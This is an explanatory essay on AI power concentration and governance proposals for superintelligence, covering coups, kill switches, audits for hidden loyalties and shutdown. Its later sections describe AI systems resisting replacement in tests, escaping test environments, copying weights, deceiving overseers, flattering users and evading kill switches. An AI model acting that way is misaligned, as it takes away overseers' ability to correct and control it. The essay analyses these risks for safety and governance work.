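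For comparison, the world has the equivalent of about 20 million full-time workers in research and development. A single developer would have 2,500 times as many workers at the top of the range and a quarter as many at the bottom. Forethought claims that AI labour in military research, hacking and strategy could exceed the world's present effort by orders of magnitude. That is clearly true at the top of the range, but at the bottom it depends on how few of the 20 million work in those fields.

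The calculation also assumes that all the computing power is available for this work. A chief executive who took every chip would have to stop serving customers, who would notice immediately. Taking a tenth of the chips would be much easier to hide.

### Would the leader pull away?

The danger from exclusive access depends on how far behind everyone else is. A lag in months can be misleading here, because its importance depends on how fast the technology is moving:

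gap in ability = pace of progress × lag

If a leading developer and a rival four months behind both start to improve twice as fast, and the lag stays at four months, the gap in capability becomes as large as an eight-month lag used to be. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce as much progress as three years at recent rates. In that case, a rival four months behind would trail the leader by about as much as GPT-2 trailed ChatGPT.

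METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on whether this has begun. Staff from METR, an independent evaluator, worked at the company for eleven weeks, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

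Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's combined test score has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

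When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. That could mean competitors are speeding up less and Anthropic is pulling ahead. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may instead have been too low, or that other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests. An investigation inside one company cannot show how fast the others are progressing, and they presumably use AI for research too.

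METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the project, calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration kept compounding, though she called this a naive extrapolation. She also thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic defines the threshold as observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. It said in an amended share prospectus on 10 November that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen from current ones.

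Several things make it harder for a leading developer to extend its lead. Forethought notes that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so groups with less money can often match a frontier model within a year or two. Rivals can also steal a model's weights or learn from its published answers. The leading American companies currently have similar scores on public tests, and the best open-weight models are only months behind.

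A company could still have a large hidden lead, because public tests cover only released models. If progress keeps speeding up, the gap in ability could also widen even if competitors stay the same number of months behind.

### Whether institutions would slow it down

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will limit how fast it changes society. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and long, open-ended ones. In their first tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

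This limits METR's finding, which is mainly about tasks with clear answers. If AI cannot choose good research questions, people will still have to, and step 1 of the coup scenario fails. But much AI research is easy to check. For example, researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores, so AI could greatly speed up that part of the research before it could write a respectable paper.

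Institutions can slow some routes to a coup more than others. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that fields where mistakes are dangerous adopt new technology long after its invention. The military is one such field, and its slow adoption gives people time to find a hidden loyalty in an AI system before thousands of weapons run on it.

Slow adoption of AI gives less protection against a chief executive who automates research inside the company, because this can be done without waiting for regulators or customers. Someone plotting to seize power would also ignore the rules that slow down honest users. However, building secret weapons would still require factories and materials. If an army relied on human soldiers, a hacker could disable its equipment but could not give orders to its troops. Much of the protection therefore depends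 on governments staying cautious about autonomous weapons, which would be hard in a war.

### The danger of giving it to everyone

Sharing the most capable models widely is the obvious remedy for exclusive access, but it could also be disastrous. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019), explains why by comparing inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn inventions that are useful or a mixture of good and bad, but the urn may also contain a black ball, an invention that by default devastates the civilisation that draws it. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear explosion by heating sand in a microwave oven. Only a few people would want to, but the police could not monitor every home.

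Suppose each holder of a destructive technology has a probability *p* of using it in a given year, and there are *N* holders acting independently. The chance that at least one of them uses it is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If *p* is one in a million, the chance is about 0.001% with ten holders, 0.01% with a hundred, and over 99.99% with ten million.

Bostrom concludes that a world with such a technology would need policing that could stop any individual or small group, and global governance that could stop any state. He recognises that these powers could also support a tyranny. Someone planning a coup would have strong reason to seek control of them.

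Sharing an ability makes it more likely that somebody will misuse it, but less likely that one holder can overpower the rest. Which effect matters more depends on whether the others can defend themselves. Much of the advantage of having a brilliant campaign strategist would cancel out if a thousand political groups had equally good ones. But giving a thousand groups the ability to design a pandemic virus would protect nobody, because people would die before anyone could produce a vaccine.

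Forethought therefore recommends different levels of access for different abilities. It would make strategic advice public wherever possible, give hacking ability first to people who secure critical systems, and keep weapons research under the supervision of several government bodies. Where an ability is too dangerous to publish, it recommends sharing it with a number of trusted parties who also monitor one another. In the example above, going from one holder to a hundred adds very little risk of misuse but makes it much harder for any of them to act unopposed. This argument is weakest in assuming that *p* stays at one in a million, because people who reach the top of governments and companies may want power more than most. Sharing an ability with a hundred institutions also gives thieves more targets.

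This middle course works only for abilities that are not yet public. Hacking ability reaches open-weight models within months, so a trusted group has little time to prepare.

### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose power even if nobody plots to seize it and nobody has a monopoly on advanced AI. According to the paper, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people can vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot function without human work and participation. As AI replaces that participation, people lose bargaining power, even if every AI system does what its user wants.

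The accountant who rents Claude could keep affordable access throughout this process. Her employer also rents Claude, and eventually it no longer needs an accountant. A firm that kept her on out of kindness would have higher costs than its competitors. Her government collects less tax from wages and more from companies that run AI, so it gives more weight to what those companies want. AI systems also produce more of the news, films and conversation that shape her opinions. Each change makes the others harder to reverse, since companies with more money can influence both politics and culture. She can still vote, but companies and the government depend less and less on her cooperation.

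Giving a worker access to the same model as her employer would not make them equal, because the employer can afford to run thousands of copies. Broad ownership of AI companies, or taxes on their profits that fund a public income, would help her more than a better chatbot. It is unclear whether governments would keep such arrangements once they no longer needed their citizens' work.

Norway gives some reason for hope, because it has remained a democracy while getting a large part of its public revenue from oil. Many other oil states never became democracies. But Norway had strong democratic institutions before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to staff its army, schools and hospitals. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put any company or state that slows down at a disadvantage. If Kapoor and colleagues are right about institutions, the process will be slow enough for voters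 to respond, though a gradual loss is also easier to ignore than a coup.

### Safeguards and where the model runs

Forethought recommends giving trusted people outside a small leadership, including legislators from all major parties, the same AI access as the leaders. This is easiest when a developer hosts the model, because it only has to open accounts, but the developer can also close those accounts or quietly supply a weaker model. A legislature with its own copy of the weights would avoid this problem but would need a data centre to use them well. Equal access has to include computing power as well as the model, because a committee with a hundred AI workers could not keep up with a president who had a million.

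Audits for hidden loyalties depend on the developer's cooperation, whether or not the model is hosted centrally. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model with a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send prompts, failed. Publishing the weights would let more people search for a hidden loyalty, though usually without the training data.

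That experiment was easier than the real task would be, because nobody with superhuman AI had tried to hide the goal. An auditor also has to confirm that the model in use is the one it examined. To do so, it can compute a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Checking the fingerprint requires a copy of the weights, so a customer of a hosted model has to trust the host.

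METR's visit to Anthropic is an early test of outside scrutiny. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public would not have heard this from Anthropic alone. But Anthropic could redact what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This was a fair reason, since helping competitors move faster has its own risks, but it left legislators unable to judge from the published version whether one company is getting too far ahead.

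Logging internal use depends most on central hosting. If the weights stay on a controlled system, every request can leave a record, and reviewers can look for attempts to corrupt the next model and for large, unexplained uses of computing power. Nobody can require such a record from a person who runs a downloaded copy at home. Logs are useless if the chief executive can delete them or take the weights elsewhere, so Forethought wants the system to withstand even the most senior insiders, for example by requiring several people to approve access to a version without safeguards. A military that runs its own copy keeps its own logs, so somebody outside the chain of command would have to read them.

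Developers can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, and because this training is stored in the weights, it can work wherever the model runs. Such refusals would be most valuable in military systems, because soldiers' refusal to obey has traditionally been the last obstacle to a coup. Since retraining can remove the refusals, the people who operate the weapons should not be able to retrain the models on their own.

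It is also hard to decide what an AI system should do when lawful authority is in dispute. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the law is on their side. If the AI always obeyed a committee appointed to interpret the law, the committee could itself stage a coup. Forethought has no full solution and recommends testing models on a huge range of difficult cases before anyone depends on them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that suppliers will struggle to insist on refusals that a government dislikes. But the Pentagon's own condition, "any lawful use", still leaves room for a model to refuse plainly illegal orders.

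A leader determined to seize power would try to remove all of these safeguards. Forethought argues for introducing them while nobody can be sure who will end up in the lead, because even powerful people then have reason to fear someone else's coup. A company or president who already expected to win would have much less reason to agree to them.

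## Proposals for who should hold superintelligent systems

Forethought wants its safeguards against coups to work whoever takes the lead in AI. Other writers have asked who should hold a superintelligence. Their answers include a group of governments, companies with shareholders worldwide, every individual, and nobody until the technology is safer.

Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes two problems posed by extremely advanced AI. The control problem is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend. The political problem is how to make sure that the people who hold such an AI use it for the common good. Bostrom asks whether openness, by which he mainly means publishing code and research promptly, would help with either.

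### What openness does to a race

If every developer can use the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them. This makes one group less likely to keep the benefits of AI for itself, which helps with the political problem, but it also makes the race closer. Bostrom supposes that a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead could add it and still finish first, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful developer go first. With more competitors, it is also less likely that all of them will wait. If ten developers each had an independent 90% chance of waiting, the chance that all ten waited would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

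Openness could help a small group win. When developers keep everything secret, each has to make every discovery itself, which gives large projects a disproportionate advantage. When they publish, the winner may need only one final insight. Suppose one project has 1,000 researchers and a hundred small groups have ten each. Together, the small groups have about a 1% chance of winning if each group's chance is proportional to the square of its size, and a 50% chance if it is proportional to size. Training costs have risen so much since 2017 that a ten-person group would now need someone else's data centre, unless its insight also made training far cheaper.

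Bostrom concluded that developers should be open about safety methods and goals, but publishing code and science late in the race would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. A developer could publish early and stop later, but its early openness would not commit it to sharing anything important. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-3's weights in 2020, though Bostrom quotes Elon Musk, one of its founders, saying that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI."

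### One project run by governments

Some people want the United States, alone or with allies, to merge the leading developers into one project, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any useful work a person can do. Many researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after.

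Forethought could not tell whether a merger would ease the race with China. Pooling chips might give America a larger lead and therefore more time to pause. But China could merge its own developers, and a government that had set up a project to beat China would find it politically hard to pause. The effect on security was also unclear, because a single project would have fewer systems to defend but attract more serious attacks.

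The effect on power was clearer, because a single project would lack two checks that competing companies provide. Competing companies have a strong reason to sell their best models, and they employ people who could recognise and expose a rival's misconduct. A single project would also work closely with one president. Forethought's best guess, which it called very uncertain, was that merging would do more harm than good. It preferred arrangements such as a central project that trains and tests models but must share versions nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them.

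Forethought's work-in-progress note *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively favours a multinational project modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental consortium that built a global satellite network. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project. Other countries that also stopped would get cheap, restricted API access and some of the shares, while countries that refused would lose all trade in AI.

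The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing weights, deploying a model or changing its basic goals would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. If every share carried a vote, the nine founders together would have 67% of the votes, just over two-thirds. The other countries could not outvote the United States on such a decision, but any four founders could block it.

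Votes alone would not restrain a country with most of the hardware. The note therefore proposes putting half the data centres outside the United States, giving the leaders of all the founding governments access to kill switches, and encrypting the weights so that at least six founders must cooperate to unlock them. Cryptographers can split a key this way. In a simpler case, any two of three governments should be able to recover the number 7. Each government receives one of the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. Any two points determine the line, which crosses the vertical axis at 7, but many lines pass through a single point, so one government cannot recover the number alone. Requiring six governments works the same way, using a curve that takes six points to determine.

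In an earlier paper, Forethought asked what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it became hugely powerful. The later note proposes the split key and kill switches to prevent this, and they are better safeguards than a promise. But the weights must normally be unlocked for a model to run, so whoever controls a working data centre may be able to copy them. The kill switches would also have to survive an attempt by the host country to remove them.

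### Companies that anyone can invest in

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests letting one or more companies develop AGI and allowing people and governments everywhere to buy their shares. The host government, probably that of the United States, would set safety rules and promise not to nationalise the companies. Bostrom calls this close to the status quo and says he is not strongly convinced of it. He likes that it relies on existing company and property law, whereas a treaty organisation might take years to set up.

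Bostrom also argues that his proposal would be less unequal than a national project, as measured by the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything. If a fraction *s* of the population shares everything equally and the rest have nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *s*. Americans are about 4.2% of humanity, so a project owned equally by all of them would score about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's existing shareholdings. This small improvement would still leave most people with almost nothing, though he expects taxes on the profits to spread the money further.

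Wide ownership also does not guarantee wide control. In Bostrom's example, class A shares carry one vote each and class C shares carry 1,000. If a company had 999,000 class A shares and 1,000 class C shares, the class C owners would hold 0.1% of the shares but a majority of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too, but founders who already control their companies may not agree.

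Investors' main worry would be a government that takes over the company when it becomes valuable enough. Bostrom hopes that powerful people who own shares would oppose this. He also suggests putting some data centres abroad and giving foreign governments a shared kill switch. Each of *M* countries would regularly send the data centres a signed message, and they would keep running only while at least *N* messages arrived. Stopping them would then take

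*M* − *N* + 1 countries

With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to stay silent at the same time to shut the company down, so no single government could do it.

A host government can exclude foreigners without seizing anything, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. A French investor with shares in Anthropic would have lost access to Fable 5 like any other foreigner. Bostrom accepts that the host might restrict sales, even to its own citizens, and that rivals such as China might keep their own projects for that reason. He replies that foreigners would be worse off under a national project, which would give them neither profits nor votes. This answers the concern about money well, but foreigners could still be denied access to the model.

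Bostrom intends the plan mainly for the period before full superintelligence. If AI advanced very quickly, ordinary rule-making would be too slow, and he thinks officials might have to work inside the company or become partners in it. The plan would then be fairly similar to a state-led project.

### States that sabotage each other's projects

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who later joined Meta to lead its AI work. They expect that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence first. If one state made a bid for dominance, the others would disable its project by means ranging from spying and cyberattacks to bombing data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

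The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear power that attacks can expect a devastating reply. Under MAIM, by contrast, the sabotage comes before the rival has its weapon. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say the activity most worth stopping is a fully autonomous research programme in which AI designs the next AI. Companies could presumably keep developing and selling AI that rival states did not find threatening.

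For this to work, states must be able to see what their rivals are doing and still damage it. Hendrycks and Khoja think they can, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, most developers have weak security, and the chip supply chain is fragile. They want governments to state in advance what would provoke them, start with mild interference, and gradually replace spying with agreed inspections.

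Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary from the research organisation RAND, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that stops its project loses the project, which is also what happens if a rival sabotages it. Let *V* be the value of success, *q* the chance of sabotage and *C* the extra harm that sabotage does beyond the loss of the project. Taking stopping as zero, continuing is worthwhile if

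(1 − *q*)*V* > *qC*

If *C* is zero, a state should continue unless sabotage is certain. If *C* is half of *V*, it should stop once the chance of sabotage passes two-thirds.

Hendrycks and Khoja do not use these terms, but their answer implies that *C* would be well above zero. A state that continued its project would have to spend heavily to protect it and would face steadily harsher measures. Rivals could still push it towards less risky methods, and they would learn its intentions from its refusal to negotiate.

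The danger of war is harder to answer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports some use of deterrence but warns that it could lead to military escalation. If projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence creates this danger with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings reduce it. They also advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like an escalation. But a developer needs strong security to keep its weights from terrorists and thieves, and a foreign government may not be able to tell whether the security is meant to stop them or to stop sabotage by rival states.

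Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, proposes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the two sides rely on restraint, reassurance and greater resilience instead of threatening preventive war.

### A superintelligence for everyone

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a decentralised approach called d/acc in 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that society can stay safe without a central authority. In 2025 he added an emergency measure to slow AI development for everyone at once. Large AI chips would run only with weekly signatures from three international bodies, and the signatures would cover all such chips or none.

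Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, would distribute the AI itself. In his July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, he promised everyone an AI that understands their goals and helps achieve them. He contrasted this plan with that of companies that wanted to automate all valuable work and leave people living on a share of the output.

Zuckerberg gave the safety argument at length in August 2026, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. According to the advertising trade site PPC Land, he argues in the essay that people's values conflict, so no single AI could be benevolent towards everyone. He wants many people to have strong AI so that none can dominate. For example, he says one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into everything, but if everyone had one, people would repair their systems.

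This works only if defence keeps up with attack, as Buterin recognises, and Bostrom warns in his vulnerable-world argument that it may not. Zuckerberg says he is less confident about biological weapons than about hacking. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have not often done so, and he would change strategy if harmful cases began to appear. If the first case were an engineered pandemic, changing strategy then could be too late.

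PPC Land also objects that Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone does, and leaves out a more likely one where everyone has some but a few have much more. Meta plans to auction computing power to paying users, so a company could presumably buy a far more capable service than a family on the free plan.

Meta's conduct has also been less open than "for everyone" suggests. The 2025 letter said the company would be careful about what it made open source, and Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, took this as a sign that Meta might scale back its earlier commitment. The 2026 essay promised to "resume releasing some open source models soon," which indicates that Meta had paused. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that it released two openly licensed models the same day, one of them small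 enough for a personal computer. Neither the pause nor the releases show whether Meta would publish the weights of a superintelligence.

If Meta did not release the weights, people would use their personal superintelligence through an account on Meta's computers. They could choose their agent's goals, and Zuckerberg promises a private mode whose contents even Meta could not read. He says the most dangerous course would be for a developer to keep powerful models for itself, but Meta would still control the weights and could end the service.

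### Nobody, for now

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on dangers from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and until the public strongly supports it. Under the ban, people could keep using today's models. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the institute, told Fortune (2026) that Meta's plan would lead to "human replacement and disempowerment". He said governments should arrange a pause and steer developers towards AI tools that people can control.

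The Statement is very short and does not say who would enforce the ban. For the ban to work, every country capable of training a superintelligence would have to join, and inspectors would need to find secret projects. Their job would get harder every year as training a model of a given ability takes less computing power. If that requirement keeps falling threefold a year, a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10²⁴ after three years to keep out the same models. That is not far above what the Marin project plans to use for its open model.

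Critics of a ban on superintelligence object that a state that cheated would have no competitors. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without a reliable means of detecting and stopping violations, which they think could be built through deterrence. Researchers who have drafted a treaty for such a ban concede that it would mean giving up useful AI, could expose secrets to inspectors and might help authoritarian governments, but they argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse. The ban also has no obvious end, since scientists may never agree that a system nobody has built would be safe.

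### The five proposals side by side

| Proposal | Who could use it | Who could change it | Who could stop it | What must be true | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational project | Members and other cooperating countries | The project, with most founders' consent for major changes | Founding governments | It keeps a large lead and its members obey the rules | It could become too powerful to hold to its rules |
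| Widely held companies | Customers, where the host government allows | Each company, within the host's rules | The company, the host or several foreign governments together | The host respects investors' rights | The host can take control or exclude foreigners |
| Mutual deterrence | No state alone; weaker AI stays in use | Developers, within limits that rivals tolerate | Any rival able to sabotage it | Rivals can see a project and still damage it | Sabotage could lead to war |
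| Wide distribution | Everyone, though not equally | Users adjust their own agents; anyone can alter published weights | The host; nobody, once the weights are public | Defence keeps up with attack | One misuse could be catastrophic |
| Ban for now | Nobody | Nobody | Governments, by preventing training | All capable states join and can catch cheats | A cheat would have no competitors |

Some of these proposals could be combined. Rival states might use the threat of sabotage to enforce a ban, and a multinational project could sell shares to the public. Wide distribution of weights would be much harder to combine with any plan that relies on one developer having time to pause.

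Two other proposals from 2026 do not specify a holder. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to prepare for several possible outcomes without trying to win the race or slow it down. They recommend a more resilient AI industry and defences against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. These measures would be useful under any of the five proposals, but they leave open who decides what the strongest system does.

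Garrido-Merchán suggests managing data, models and computing power as a commons, a resource whose users set the rules together. He draws on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who found that communities had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for centuries without private owners or state control. The successful communities had clear membership, monitors answerable to the users, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated or serious offences. A group of universities could share a training cluster this way. The method suits superintelligence less well, because the first offence could destroy the community before it had a chance to learn, and very few organisations own frontier computing power.

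### Switching off a system that society depends on

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 within hours, the model had been on sale for three days and its older models were still running. A superintelligence that had managed hospitals, factories and power grids for years would be much harder to stop. Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that it will cause a disaster costing *H*, and switching it off would cost *C*. They should stop it if

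*p* × *H* > *C*

If a disaster would cost $100 trillion and a shutdown $1 trillion, a shutdown is worthwhile once officials think the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the economy comes to depend on the system and a shutdown costs $30 trillion, that threshold rises to 30%. Money is a poor measure of a disaster that could kill everyone, but officials would still be weighing certain, immediate harm against a possible disaster later.

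Dependence on a system would weaken every kill switch in these proposals. A foreign government might hesitate to stop data centres that also ran its own hospitals, and the host country would know this. A rival considering sabotage under MAIM might hesitate for the same reason if its own economy used the system. Holders could make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping an older, well-understood model ready to take over essential work and by practising the handover. But an idle reserve is expensive, and a company would be under pressure to drop it if its competitors did without one.

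The system might also resist being shut down. Some Claude models misbehaved in tests with fictional scenarios when they faced replacement, and current models have got out of test environments. A superintelligence could try to copy its weights to other computers, deceive the people watching it or persuade them not to act. Using a kill switch in a project's data centres, or bombing them, would not stop a copy running somewhere else.

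Bostrom's signed-message design has one advantage over an ordinary off switch, which fails if the system blocks the command to stop. In his design, blocking messages shuts the data centres down, so to keep running the system would have to forge enough signatures, win over enough governments or disable the check in the hardware. However, a network failure or a hostile hacker could also cause a shutdown, and that risk would tempt operators to bypass the check. Bostrom proposed the mechanism to protect investors from the American government, which is easier to resist than a superintelligence that may have helped design the chips.

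### Owning a system without controlling it

Shares, votes and treaties can determine who may give a system instructions, but they cannot make the system follow those instructions. If the control problem remains unsolved, a board could vote to change a superintelligence's goals and find that the system no longer cooperates with retraining. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a superintelligence might escape its builder's control, especially if AI had designed it with little human oversight. They think even the allies of a country that built one would have reason for alarm.

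The stakes are highest if one system gets far ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes how the first project to reach superintelligence might quickly automate the economy, build an army and disarm other countries. The project's leaders could choose to give power back, for example by publishing the system's weights, but only if they controlled the system.

Zuckerberg hopes that many AI systems would keep one another in check. Bostrom considered this argument in 2017 and doubted it. He points out that competition among human beings did not save the other human species they once lived alongside. Several AIs might also share a flaw. If five systems each had an independent 10% chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that all five had one would be 1 in 100,000. If all five were slightly altered copies of one model, the chance would be close to 10%. Publishing weights encourages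 such copying, as the many products based on a few Chinese models show.

Zuckerberg also argues that if billions of people use and examine personal agents, developers will have solved the problem of making AI serve individuals. The case of GPT-4o suggests that wide use is not enough, because the model was popular and still flattered people. A system clever enough to hide its aims could pass users' scrutiny even more easily.

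Which of the five proposals people prefer depends partly on how likely they think a loss of control is. Forethought's 2024 paper put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many researchers give, and treated concentrated power as the greater concern. In an interview with Rodriguez, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo said he expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, and put the chance of a good future at about 25–30%. He wants countries to agree to limit AI and to verify the limits through the hardware. Because he thinks a handful of superintelligent systems would end up controlling almost everything, he also wants the public to choose those systems' values democratically. Developers would still have to find a way to give a system the chosen values and confirm that it had them.
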